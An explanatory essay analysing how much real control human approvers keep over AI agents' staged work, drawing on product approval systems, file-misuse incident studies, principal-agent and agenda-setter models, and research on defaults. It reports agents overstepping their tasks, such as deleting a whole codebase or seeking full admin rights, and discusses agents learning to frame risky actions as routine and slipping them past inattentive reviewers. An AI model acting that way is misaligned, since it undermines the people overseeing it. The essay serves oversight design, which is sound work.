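# How much choice human approval leaves when an AI agent has prepared the work

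## What has already been decided when an agent asks for approval?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a file system, a browser or email. It is built around a language model, which can only take in and produce text. To act, the model writes a structured request called a tool call. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents damage, delete and leak files, reports that a single session may repeat this loop hundreds of times. Many agents write software, but agents for other tasks work the same way. For example, OpenAI offers an agent inside ChatGPT that fills in web forms, edits spreadsheets and works with a user's email.

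Because agents act on real files and accounts, most products let a person stop them. The harness pauses so that someone can review the agent's proposal, which takes effect only if that person accepts it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026 and found this kind of approval in 15. The approver is the person who can accept, refuse or change the proposal. Staged work is work that an agent has finished up to the point of taking effect, together with its explanation and pre-filled settings.

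Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its storage costs. The agent searches the company's cloud account, finds that customer logs (records of what each customer did and when) fill much of the space, and prepares to delete every log older than 90 days. It then asks an employee for approval, showing a one-line summary, "removes stale logs, tests pass", a scope setting already set to "all regions", and an "Approve" button. No logs have been deleted yet, and the employee is free to refuse. But the agent has already made many choices, and how many of them the employee can still see or change depends partly on when the agent asks.

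### Before, during and after the work

An agent can ask for approval of a plan before it starts, a single action along the way, or a finished result. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They found that practitioners also supervise agents at these three stages, by setting limits in advance, watching the agent run, and reviewing what it produced.

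A plan comes first, when changing course is still easy. In the storage case, the plan might be to find the largest stores, delete the old logs and run the tests. Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* describes how the company's coding agent, Jules, shows its steps and assumptions before it writes any code. The user can question a step or ask for a new version. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a plan mode in which it reads and explores but normally cannot edit the user's source files until someone accepts the plan. Google added a second agent to criticise and refine plans that go ahead without a person's approval. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports that this reduced task failures by 9.5%.

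During the work, an agent asks for approval through a permission prompt, which is a request to approve one action, such as running a command or sending a file, before the agent takes it. The storage agent might ask to run the deletion command. Products differ a good deal in how often they show these prompts. In March 2026 Claude Code's default was to ask before every file write and every shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In August Anthropic began to hand these requests to an automated reviewer, a model that approves or blocks actions in place of a person. It looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the prompts go back to the user, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude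 Code* (2026). The change first covered individual and team subscriptions, and in current versions automated review is the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex instead asks for approval when an action would cross a set boundary. It edits files and runs commands freely inside its workspace, but asks before editing files elsewhere or running commands that need the network. A call to an outside tool always needs approval if the tool's maker has labelled it destructive. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the user answers these requests unless someone changes the setting to an automated reviewer. When OpenAI launched the ChatGPT agent in 2025, it promised that the agent would ask before "actions of consequence", which leaves a lot to the judgement of the person or system that decides which actions qualify.

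The same action can therefore trigger an approval prompt in one product and not in another. Zhong and colleagues compared how six coding agents handled changes to a file in the user's project when using their built-in editing tools. By default, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot asked first, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor made the change without asking.

Approval of a finished result usually means reviewing a pull request, which is a set of changes proposed for the main code. The storage agent could write a clean-up script and submit it this way. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, delivers its work as pull requests, and where a project requires approvals, they must come from someone other than the person who asked for the work. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* also describes a separate button, "Approve and run workflows", that lets automated jobs run on the new code, since those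 jobs may have access to passwords and keys. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot itself give an approval that counts towards the required number. This option is off by default, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

As agents ask for approval less often during the work, human approval depends more on checking the finished result. Adobe and Nuro, two of the companies that Anthropic presents as users of its automated reviewer, let agents run unattended and have engineers look at the pull requests afterwards, when the agent has already made nearly every choice.

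### What the agent settled in the storage request

When the employee sees the request to delete the logs, six things have already been decided: how to interpret the task, which options to consider, the 90-day threshold, the scope of the deletion, what evidence to show, and what happens if the employee refuses.

The company asked for lower costs and did not mention deletion. It might have meant compressing the logs, moving them to cheaper storage, or finding out why there were so many. Misreadings like this are common in the 290 public reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected. In 76 of them the agent pursued a different goal from the user's, for example deleting files when asked to archive them. In 50 it went too far. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all of the project's code. People post such reports when something has gone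 wrong, so the counts don't measure how often agents misread a task, but they do suggest that the damage agents cause often starts with a misreading. An agent could ask what the user meant, but according to Anthropic, when Claude Code's automated reviewer is switched on, it nudges the model to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions unless the user's instructions call for them. The agent therefore tends to settle on a reading early and without the user.

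By the time the agent asks for approval to delete the logs, it has narrowed the options to one. It may have compared deletion with archiving and found archiving too expensive, or it may never have considered archiving. The approval screen would look the same either way. The employee has to choose between deleting the logs and leaving the storage bill as it is.

For customer logs, the 90-day threshold is a policy decision, though for some other kinds of log it would be a technical detail. It determines how far back the company can trace a fraud or check a disputed bill, and different departments would probably choose different thresholds if anyone asked them.

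The scope "all regions" treats every country alike, although the rules on how long a company must keep records vary between countries. The employee can change this setting instead of only answering yes or no, but first has to realise that it matters. Agents sometimes try to do more than the task needs. In an incident inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to get a role with full administrative control over the account, which the automated reviewer blocked.

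The agent has also chosen the evidence the approver sees. Calling the logs "stale" in the summary already assumes that nobody needs them. "Tests pass" is true and reassuring but has almost no bearing on the question, because software tests check whether programs still run, not whether the legal department wants last year's records. Ordinary permission prompts have a related weakness, because they show the command but not its effect, which the approver needs to know. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a routine command to build a program. If one of the program's components is malicious, the command can quietly read the user's login key, and the prompt would look the same. They traced 31 of their reports to prompts that gave too little information to judge. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a study of redesigned approval screens, adds that in a task of many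 steps, the information needed to judge an action may be somewhere else entirely.

After a refusal, the agent might stop, propose 180 days instead, or free the space in some other way that never triggers a prompt. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of internal use at OpenAI, in which Codex's automated reviewer denied seven actions. The agent continued by a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Continuing is useful if the employee objects only to one command, but wrong if they object to deleting customer logs at all, and the agent can't tell which from a click on "refuse". Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users reject either a single action or the whole approach.

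An approval system also needs a rule for what happens when nobody responds. If a user navigates away from a plan in Jules, Jules approves the plan automatically after a while. Google explains that the timer is there so that nobody has to "babysit". For risky operations, however, Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends that if no reviewer answers in time, the request should go to someone else or default to a safe outcome, typically being blocked.

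A user who says yes can approve more than they realize. When Claude Code presents a plan, the first option is normally "Yes, and use auto mode", which accepts the plan and also hands later permission decisions to the automated reviewer. The option that lets the user review edits comes second, according to Anthropic's documentation.

The agent's choices can still be legitimate. Delegating a task means letting someone else make decisions, and an approver who had to reconsider all six would have been better off doing the work alone. If these were debugging logs that nobody had opened in years, the employee might be glad not to think about thresholds. The problem arises when a choice matters to the company and the screen doesn't show that the agent made it.

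### Why a high approval rate proves little

The catch rate and the false refusal rate are better measures of whether a company's approvers are paying attention than the approval rate. The catch rate is the share of harmful or faulty requests that the approver refuses or corrects. The false refusal rate is the share of sound requests that the approver refuses. The approval rate, which the company will probably look at first, is the share of all requests approved, good and bad together.

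Three hypothetical approvers each review the same 1,000 requests, 10 of which are harmful. The first never makes a mistake, the second approves everything, and the third arbitrarily rejects 10 sound requests and approves the rest.

| Approver | Requests approved | Approval rate | Catch rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 990 | 99.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Inattentive | 1,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
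| Arbitrary | 990 | 99.0% | 0% | 1.0% |

The perfect approver and the inattentive one differ by a single percentage point, and the arbitrary one, who caught nothing, matches the perfect one exactly. In general, if *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false refusal rate, then

approval rate = *h*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*).

With *h* at 1%, raising the catch rate from 0% to 100% lowers the approval rate by one percentage point. If one request in ten were harmful, a perfect approver would approve 90% of requests. The approval rate therefore depends heavily on what the agent asks for, and interpreting it requires knowing *h*.

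In a snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 of a Codex agent's 10,000 actions needed approval, and Codex's automated reviewer approved 713 of them, or 99.0%. But when the same team gave the reviewer artificial cases of an agent overstepping its task, it refused 90.3%, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show that review is a formality. The rate is just as ambiguous for people. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic reads this as a sign that they click by reflex, but grants that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

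An approval is a rubber stamp if the approver would have given it whatever the request contained. A single approval can't show this, because it doesn't show what the approver would have done with a different request. A perfect approver and an inattentive one would both approve all 990 sound requests, so the log of those decisions would look the same for both.

### What a person can still add

The main reason to ask a person is that they may know things the agent doesn't. A prompt such as "cut storage costs" leaves out most of what the company cares about, and Wang and colleagues argue that no model, however capable, can recover information that nobody gave it. They cite experiments in which letting agents ask for clarification raised task success by up to 74%. The employee in the storage case may know that a customer is disputing an invoice from last spring, or that the fraud team looks back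 a full year. A glance at "older than 90 days" could be enough to remind them.

The employee could have mentioned all this at the start, or the company could have written a standing rule, which is a decision made in advance to allow all actions of a given type, forbid them, or refer them to a person. Either would work for things that somebody thought of in advance, and probably better than a prompt. But people often don't notice that a fact matters until they see a concrete proposal that conflicts with it.

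Wang and colleagues also cite current practice. As of April 2026, all 21 systems they examined kept people involved in security decisions, and none relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. This evidence carries less weight since Anthropic changed its default in August, at least for single actions. The change does not affect the argument from missing knowledge, because an automated reviewer lacks the information about the disputed invoice too.

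The other reason is that some actions cannot be undone. In 40% of the incidents whose outcome Zhong and colleagues could establish, the harm was not fully reversible, with total data loss in 23% and partial loss in 17%. Deleting logs that have no backup would also cause this kind of harm. AWS lists data deletion among the operations that call for stricter approval. Anthropic is confident in the automated reviewer but still advises users to check Claude's actions themselves when the stakes for live systems are high.

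Staging can give the approver something more useful to review than a command. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files. The agent works as if the changes had happened. The user then sees a list of what it added, altered, renamed and deleted, and either commits the changes or discards them. The agent cannot commit them itself. On 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents that could inspect the results of their own commands noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but they stayed in staging, where the user could still reject them.

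## How much control does the power to say no give?

The employee in the storage case can keep the logs by refusing to delete them. How much control this gives them depends on what they know and what other options they have. A manager who signs off a subordinate's plan and a voter who can only accept or reject a school budget are in much the same position. Economists and political scientists have modelled both situations, and their models apply to the storage case with little change.

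### An approver who knows less than the proposer

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior with formal authority can always reverse her subordinate's choice, but if she knows much less than he does and their aims are close enough, she will usually let it stand, which gives him real authority.

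In their model, the two choose among projects that look identical until someone investigates. The superior's favourite project is worth *B* to her, and the subordinate's favourite is worth *b* to him. If his favourite goes ahead, she still gets a fraction α of *B*. If hers goes ahead, he gets a fraction β of *b*. At α = 1 his choice serves her perfectly. By investigating, she learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, at a cost *g*ₚ(*E*) that rises ever more steeply. He learns the same with probability *e*, at a cost *g*ₐ(*e*). Their expected payoffs are

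superior: *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*ₚ(*E*)

subordinate: *E*β*b* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*ₐ(*e*).

The first term in each line covers the case where the superior has learned the answer and picks her favourite. The second covers the case where only the subordinate knows it, so he proposes his favourite and she accepts.

If the superior investigates and succeeds, she gets *B*. But she would have got *e*α*B* on average anyway, just by accepting what the subordinate proposed. She therefore investigates up to the point where

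(1 − α*e*)*B* = *g*ₚ′(*E*),

which is where a little more certainty costs as much as it brings in. The left side shrinks as α or *e* rises, so she checks less when the subordinate is better informed or closer to her aims.

Suppose the best plan for the logs is worth $1,000 to the employee, and finding it with probability *E* costs $500 × *E*². The condition then gives *E* = 1 − α*e*. With a mediocre agent (α and *e* both 0.5), the employee works out the answer independently 75% of the time. With a good one (α = 0.9, *e* = 0.95), this falls to about 15%, and the share of cases settled by the agent's proposal rises from 12.5% to 81%. The employee loses most of their control, but their expected payoff rises from about $531 to about $866.

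An employee who reviews staged work starts looking only after there is a proposal. In that version of the model, *e* drops out, the condition becomes (1 − α)*B* = *g*ₚ′(*E*), and only α matters. For an AI agent, α has to reflect competence as well as aims. An agent that misunderstands what the logs are for has a low α even if it has no self-interested aims.

For an employee who has learned nothing, picking a plan blindly is a bad idea because the model assumes that at least one plan is disastrous. Accepting brings α*B*, which is more than the zero that refusing brings, so accepting is the best choice in the model. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping.

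The argument assumes that the proposal can't leave the approver worse off than doing nothing. Deleting logs that the company needs in a dispute could easily violate that assumption. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case where one project would cause the superior a loss. Even if she knows nothing herself, she can use her veto by withholding approval until the subordinate gives her verifiable information that rules out the harmful project. The employee could likewise refuse until the agent shows that none of the logs belong to an open dispute. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) similarly treats human approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and genuinely override or escalate.

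Several conditions shift real authority to the subordinate while the superior keeps the right to decide. One is overload. In the storage example, an employee who oversees one mediocre agent would investigate its proposal with a probability of 75%, but with five such agents the probability falls to 15% for each proposal. Urgency has a similar effect because checking delays the benefit, and a superior who trusts the subordinate enough approves without looking. Paying the subordinate for results brings his proposals closer to her aims, which gives her less reason to check them. Superiors who share the benefit may each leave the checking to the others, at least when it doesn't become too burdensome for any one of them. A superior can also build a reputation for overruling only in important matters, so that subordinates keep bringing her ideas. Aghion and Tirole don't count this as rubber-stamping,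 because she knows what she is approving.

Timing also affects how much control the power to say no gives. They observe that company directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives usually have to accept it. An engineer who first hears of a change when the pull request appears may be in the same position.

### An approver with only two options

Better information would not solve the whole problem. In Romer and Rosenthal's model (*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, 1978), voters know exactly what each option would bring but can still get a poor result, because someone else writes the proposal. Their main case was the local referendum on public spending. An official, the "agenda setter", drafts the budget and wants it as large as possible. Voters can only say yes or no, and if they say no, they get a fallback set in advance by law, such as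 last year's budget or no budget at all. Each voter accepts anything at least as good as the fallback, so the setter proposes the largest budget that a majority will accept.

Suppose the employee thinks a 30% cut in storage would be ideal, and dislikes a cut that is too large as much as one that is too small by the same amount. Refusal means no cut, which is 30 points from the ideal. A 60% cut is also 30 points away, so the employee will accept anything up to 60%. An agent that treats bigger savings as better can propose a 60% cut, which the employee will approve despite being no better off than with no cut.

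A worse fallback weakens the employee's position. If the logs are growing so fast that refusal is as bad as a cut of −10%, refusal is 40 points from the ideal, and the employee will accept a cut of up to 70%. In general, the largest acceptable cut is twice the ideal cut, minus the fallback.

| What refusal leaves | Cuts the employee would accept | Result if the agent wants the largest cut | Result if the agent aims for 45% | Result if the employee can amend |
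|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10% (storage grows) | −10% to 70% | 70% | 45% | 30% |
| 0% (no change) | 0% to 60% | 60% | 45% | 30% |
| 20% (automatic compression) | 20% to 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% |

If the employee can amend the proposal, they change the figure to 30% and the fallback no longer matters. Competing proposals can have a similar effect. In Romer and Rosenthal's account, open competition leads to the budget that the median voter wants, although a good enough fallback can change this result when there are several voters. An agent that offered a choice of 15%, 30% and 60% cuts would give the employee much of the control that a right to amend would. Either way, the employee has to notice that the figure can be changed, and people also often leave pre-set values alone for psychological reasons.

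Another remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to improve what happens after a refusal. In Romer and Rosenthal's example, the worse an old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve, even though its condition has no bearing on the best size for a new one. They also warned that zero-base budgeting, which makes agencies justify each programme's whole budget afresh, could raise spending on popular programmes, because rejecting the agency's proposal would leave no programme at all. Staged work can have the same problem. If a refusal throws away three hours of an agent's work just before a deadline, the employee will accept a worse plan.

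An agent can also come back with a new proposal. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) studied an agenda setter who makes a series of proposals, each adapted to the outcome of earlier votes. If preferences meet a condition that holds in many common settings, she gets her favourite outcome from any starting point, even when the voters look ahead. This applies more to committees than to a single approver, because in a legislature the setter can win over a different majority at each step, while one employee with settled preferences can keep refusing anything worse than the present bill.

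Rosenthal (1990) wrote in *The Setter Model* that the original model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. To predict a result, you have to specify what the setter and the voters want, what the rules are, how far ahead voters look and what each side knows. When the setter is an AI agent, what it wants is probably the hardest of these to specify. The numbers above are therefore best read as limits on what an approver's veto can prevent.

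### When a check pays for itself

An employee who can investigate and amend still has to decide whether to bother. Let *p* be the chance that a request contains a fault, *d* the chance that a review finds it, *L* the loss this would prevent, and *c* the cost of the review. Reviewing pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose reviewing a log deletion takes $20 of the employee's time and finds four faults in five, and an undetected fault would cost the employee's own department $5,000. The break-even rate is 20 ÷ (0.8 × 5,000), or 1 fault in 200 requests. If faults are rarer than that, the department loses money by reviewing.

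But other people may suffer too, such as the fraud team and the customers. If the loss to everyone is $100,000, the threshold falls to 1 in 4,000. At any fault rate between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 200, an employee who counts only the department's loss will skip reviews that are worth doing. At 1 in 1,000, for example, a $20 review saves the department $4 on average and everyone together $80.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) analysed a fuller version of this choice in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In the paper's model, a worker can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI system, or hand it over and check the result. Checking has diminishing returns, and finding an error helps only if the worker can then do the task properly. They assume the institution has more at stake than the worker. Workers who are poor at spotting errors then hand over tasks that the institution would rather they did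 themselves. Each worker is doing what is best for that worker, so this happens without any bias or misjudgement.

Huang and colleagues illustrate how to fit the model with data from one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician matched a panel of experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7% of cases, and the AI did so in 36.8%. With the AI's help, the clinician took about a third less time but matched the experts in only 39.5% of cases. Huang and colleagues infer that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. They don't present this as a test of the model, which would need more than one clinician.

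*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that people may have good reason to follow advice from a system less accurate than they are. If the employee would choose the right log threshold 90% of the time and the agent 85% of the time, making the choice without the agent raises the chance of getting it right by five percentage points, which may not be worth an afternoon of reading retention policies.

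### Checking as the agent improves

As agents make fewer mistakes, *p* falls, and at some point checking is no longer worth the effort. In the model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), people keep up full effort while the AI is unreliable, then cut it abruptly once reliability passes a threshold. If approvers behave like this, a company could improve its agent for months with no change in how carefully people review, and then lose most of the reviewing at once.

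Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted Aghion and Tirole's model to ask whether it helps to give a person the final say. In their version, an AI system finds the best option for the organisation with probability *E*. The person's own preferred option would bring them a benefit *b*, and the AI's option would bring them a share β of that benefit. The person's marginal gain from investigating is (1 − β*E*)*b* if they have the final say and (1 − *E*)*b* if the AI has it. With *E* = 0.9 and β = 0.5, the gain is 0.55*b* with the final say and 0.1*b* without it. Having the final say therefore preserves much of the person's motive to investigate, though that motive still weakens as the AI improves.

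Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested the prediction on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 job applications. Some received recommendations from an AI that was right about 85% of the time, and others from one that was right about 75% of the time. They knew which kind they had and earned a bonus for accuracy. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort, followed it more automatically and judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse one. The effect came mainly from more experienced recruiters. This is good evidence that the quality of a machine's advice can change how carefully people check it, but both systems were wrong far more often than 1 time in 200. People would presumably have even less incentive to check a system that is very rarely wrong.

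*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows why it gets expensive to keep people careful by rewarding correct results. With the costs above, a reward for each correct result makes the review worthwhile only if it exceeds $5,000 when 1 request in 200 is faulty, or $100,000 when 1 in 4,000 is. The company would pay this reward almost every time, because almost every request is fine without review. Yin and colleagues proved that even with more elaborate pay rules, the payment grows without limit as errors disappear, as long as the rules depend only on accuracy.

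Their remedy is to pay approvers for catching planted cases, which are known bad requests inserted among the real ones. If 1 request in 50 is planted, a bonus of $1,250 for each catch covers the $20 cost of reviewing each request, however reliable the agent becomes. The company then pays about $20 per request on average. This works only if approvers can't tell the planted cases from the rest. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes other responses that may be rational for companies: delaying better AI, doing without the human and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

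### When a rubber stamp is reasonable

If the logs are old debugging records that would cost $200 to recreate, then even at 1 fault in 100 a review prevents an average loss of only $1.60. An employee who spends $20 of time on the review wastes $18.40, so approving such requests unread is sensible. Orzach and Quist (2024), in *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration*, call this informal delegation. The manager keeps the right to decide but puts little effort into finding out more and accepts most proposals.

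Approving without review is reasonable if the typical proposal is better than refusing and a review would cost more than the loss it prevents. But *L* has to include everyone's losses, and the estimate has to allow for rare disasters. If one deletion in 10,000 would destroy records worth $2 million, each review is worth $160 on average. The employee would probably never see such a case in a whole career, and could easily conclude from experience that reviewing these requests is pointless.

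The company learns nothing about a request when an employee approves it without reading it, even if doing so is reasonable. The company can decide that unread approvals are good enough for debugging logs, but it shouldn't then list those approvals as a safeguard or blame the employee when a deletion goes wrong.

### If the proposer adapts

The threshold is based on a fixed fault rate, but the rate may change if the proposer can learn that nobody is checking. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with monitoring models, where everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct, such as cheating on taxes or embezzling company funds. In a monitoring model, more checking always improves behaviour.

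Suppose someone gains $1,000 by getting a bad request approved and loses $9,000 if the employee catches it. If reviews catch four in five bad requests, the attempt loses money on average once the employee reviews more than one request in eight, chosen at random. If the employee reviews none, bad requests will become more common until reviewing is worthwhile again. Reviews therefore also deter bad requests, a benefit that *p* × *d* × *L* leaves out.

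A proposer can also adapt by changing what it shows and when. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate gains from making the superior's investigation easier only if β is greater than *e*, that is, if her informed choice would bring him more than he expects from getting his own way. A well-informed subordinate with different aims does better by not helping her investigate. They add that he might hold back a proposal she would dislike until time is short, because she then checks less. She could treat a late proposal as a warning sign.

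An AI agent could learn to behave like this without planning to. If its developer trains it on whether people approve its requests, training strengthens whatever wins approval, including wording that makes a risky action look routine. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the general problem that when an agent's room to optimise grows faster than human oversight, the measured reward becomes a target and what it was meant to measure gets worse. An attacker can also work out which commands people approve without reading and hide a harmful step inside one of them.

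### A proposer with no interests of its own

Unlike the subordinate in these models, an AI agent has no significant cost of effort once developed, as Athey and colleagues note. They say the hard part is giving it the right objective. The low cost of effort removes one of Aghion and Tirole's main reasons for leaving a subordinate alone. In their model, the subordinate investigates until (1 − *E*)*b* = *g*ₐ′(*e*), so a superior who often overrules him gives him less reason to try. An employee can reject nine storage plans in a row without reducing the agent's effort on the tenth.

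Even when a person's work is being checked, the checking doesn't always discourage them. Orzach and Quist mention that Steve Jobs once asked Apple's designers for 50 versions of a cardboard box, and that many of them found his interventions motivating. In their model, the manager investigates only the idea that the employee brings. This can motivate the employee if their aims are close, because the manager will mostly reject ideas that would have hurt them both. This model probably describes staged work better than one in which each side competes to get its favourite project chosen. If an employee reviewing an agent's work discovers that the logs matter in a dispute, that discovery serves whatever purpose the agent had in trying to help.

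Many of an agent's mistakes come from misreading the task. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) compares AI agents with human agents in law, who must interpret their instructions, infer what the person they act for reasonably wants, and sometimes ask. Asking uses up some of the time that delegation was meant to save. In some of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent deleted files that the user wanted to archive, a mistake from which it had nothing to gain.

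An agent's misreadings are harder to anticipate than a consistent bias. A manager who knows that a department always asks for too much money can discount its requests, but an agent that misreads might keep far too many logs one week and far too few the next.

The instruction "cut storage costs" sets no limit, so an agent that treats every further saving as an improvement will act much like the budget-maximising official in Romer and Rosenthal's agenda-setter model. With a clearer instruction, the agent might aim for a 30% cut and miss. In both cases, an employee who can only say yes or no will accept any cut between 0% and 60%, so a 55% cut will pass whether the agent misunderstood the instruction or was trying to cut as much as it could.

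## How strongly do pre-set options steer people who are free to change them?

An employee who can edit the agent's request is better placed than the voters in the agenda-setter model, because they can change 90 days to a year, or "all regions" to a single country. But each of these settings is a default, which takes effect unless someone changes it, and people often leave defaults alone.

Defaults are one tool of choice architecture. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) describes choice architecture as the physical, social and psychological context in which people decide. A nudge is a change to that context that steers people without removing any option. In the storage case, the agent is the choice architect because it chose the settings on the screen and their values.

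*The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) describes a well-known experiment in which researchers asked people online whether they would be organ donors if they moved to a new state. When donating was the default, 82% chose to donate, compared with 42% when not donating was the default and 79% when there was no default. So only the default of not donating made much difference, and it went against what most people chose when there was no default.

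### Why people keep a pre-set value

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, work with three proposed routes: endorsement, ease and endowment.

Endorsement means that people read the default as a recommendation. An employee who sees "90 days" may wrongly assume that the agent looked up the company's retention policy, or at least that 90 days is normal. "All regions" may give the false impression that the agent compared the countries and found no reason to treat them differently.

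Ease is the effort saved by leaving the setting alone. Changing 90 to 180 takes a second, but working out whether 180 is right could take an afternoon. Narrowing the scope is harder still, because the employee would have to find out which countries the logs come from and what each country's law requires.

Endowment is the feeling of already having the pre-set option. People judge the alternatives against that option, and they weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. If the screen shows a saving based on 90 days and all regions, keeping more logs feels like giving up money. Endowment could also work against the agent's choice, because the company still has its logs and deleting them is a loss too. Whether the saving or the existing logs feel like the starting point probably depends on how the screen presents the request.

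### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants. Each dataset compared people who would get an option unless they opted out with people who would get it only if they opted in. Pre-setting an option raised its uptake by *d* = 0.68, or about two thirds of a standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 datasets where people chose between two options, uptake was on average 27 percentage points higher when the option was pre-set.

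For two-way choices, they converted shares into effect sizes with an arcsine formula. If *p*₁ is the share who choose an option when it is pre-set and *p*₀ the share who choose it when the alternative is pre-set, then

*d* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₀.

Suppose a third of employees would end up with "all regions" if a single region were pre-set. An effect of 0.68 means two thirds would end up with it if "all regions" were pre-set. For a less popular setting, the same effect would raise the share from 10% to 38%.

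The results behind these averages vary widely. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were significantly negative. About 98% of the variation came from something other than sampling error. White and colleagues mention a study of parents deciding whether to vaccinate their sons against human papillomavirus, in which 52% agreed when vaccination was the default and 75% when it was not. A company that changes a default on its approval screen therefore can't count on a 27-point shift.

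To look for reasons, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how far each study's design would trigger each route. Each extra point for endorsement, on a scale from 0 to 2, went with an increase of 0.32 in the default's effect (*d*). Endowment had a similar coefficient, though it fell short of significance in one of their checks. Ease made no detectable difference, but few of the studies varied it much. In practice it can vary a lot, as when Chile replaced a tick box for opting out of organ donation with a notarised statement. An agent that needs twenty minutes to redo its plan after every change of threshold would also make its defaults hard to change, and the null result for ease is weak evidence that such a delay wouldn't matter.

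The endorsement result is only suggestive, because it rests on outside coders' guesses about what participants were thinking, its *p*-value was 0.038, and most of the variation remained unexplained. But it fits other research that Jachimowicz and colleagues cite, in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever set them.

### What survives the dispute over publication bias

Researchers and journals are more likely to publish a study that found an effect, so the average of published results tends to be too high. Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of all kinds of nudges and reported an average effect of 0.43, after a correction to the paper. The first version reported an effect of 0.62 for defaults, among the strongest of the techniques. Mertens and colleagues found signs of publication bias and accepted that the true effects were probably smaller.

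Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that averages over several models of publication bias. The average effect fell to 0.04, with a 95% credible interval from 0.00 to 0.14.

Maier and colleagues estimated the effect of defaults only as part of a category called "structure", which also covers other changes to how options are arranged, such as the range on offer or the consequences attached to each. The category's adjusted effect was 0.12, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.43, and the evidence for and against any average effect was almost evenly balanced. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.23, and the data were about three times as likely if there was an effect as if there was none.

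The arcsine formula shows what these estimates would mean for the "all regions" setting, assuming that employees would split evenly without a default and that the two defaults would have equally strong effects.

| Estimate | *d* | Choose "all regions" when one region is pre-set | Choose "all regions" when it is pre-set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jachimowicz and colleagues, defaults | 0.68 | 33% | 67% |
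| Mertens and colleagues, defaults | 0.62 | 35% | 65% |
| Maier and colleagues, structure, most precise results | 0.23 | 44% | 56% |
| Maier and colleagues, structure, all results | 0.12 | 47% | 53% |

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) criticizes the correction because its models assume that true effects spread symmetrically around their average. Under that assumption, an average near zero implies that many nudges backfired and went unpublished, since 91% of the observed effects are positive. But the same data would arise if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot, and hardly any backfired, and the models can't be used to determine which explanation is right.

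Joe, Leif and Uri (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, object to the averaging itself. The largest effect among the food studies came from a cafeteria that made its pasta portions 50% larger, after which people ate more pasta. They argue that averaging this effect with the effect of a menu's wording reveals little about either, even after correcting for bias. They also suggest that for defaults the bias may lead to underestimates, because researchers see no point in testing something everybody knows. In one test, Jachimowicz and colleagues found signs that eight studies with larger effects were missing. Filling them in raised the estimate to 0.80, though they advise caution because such tests can mislead when results vary so much.

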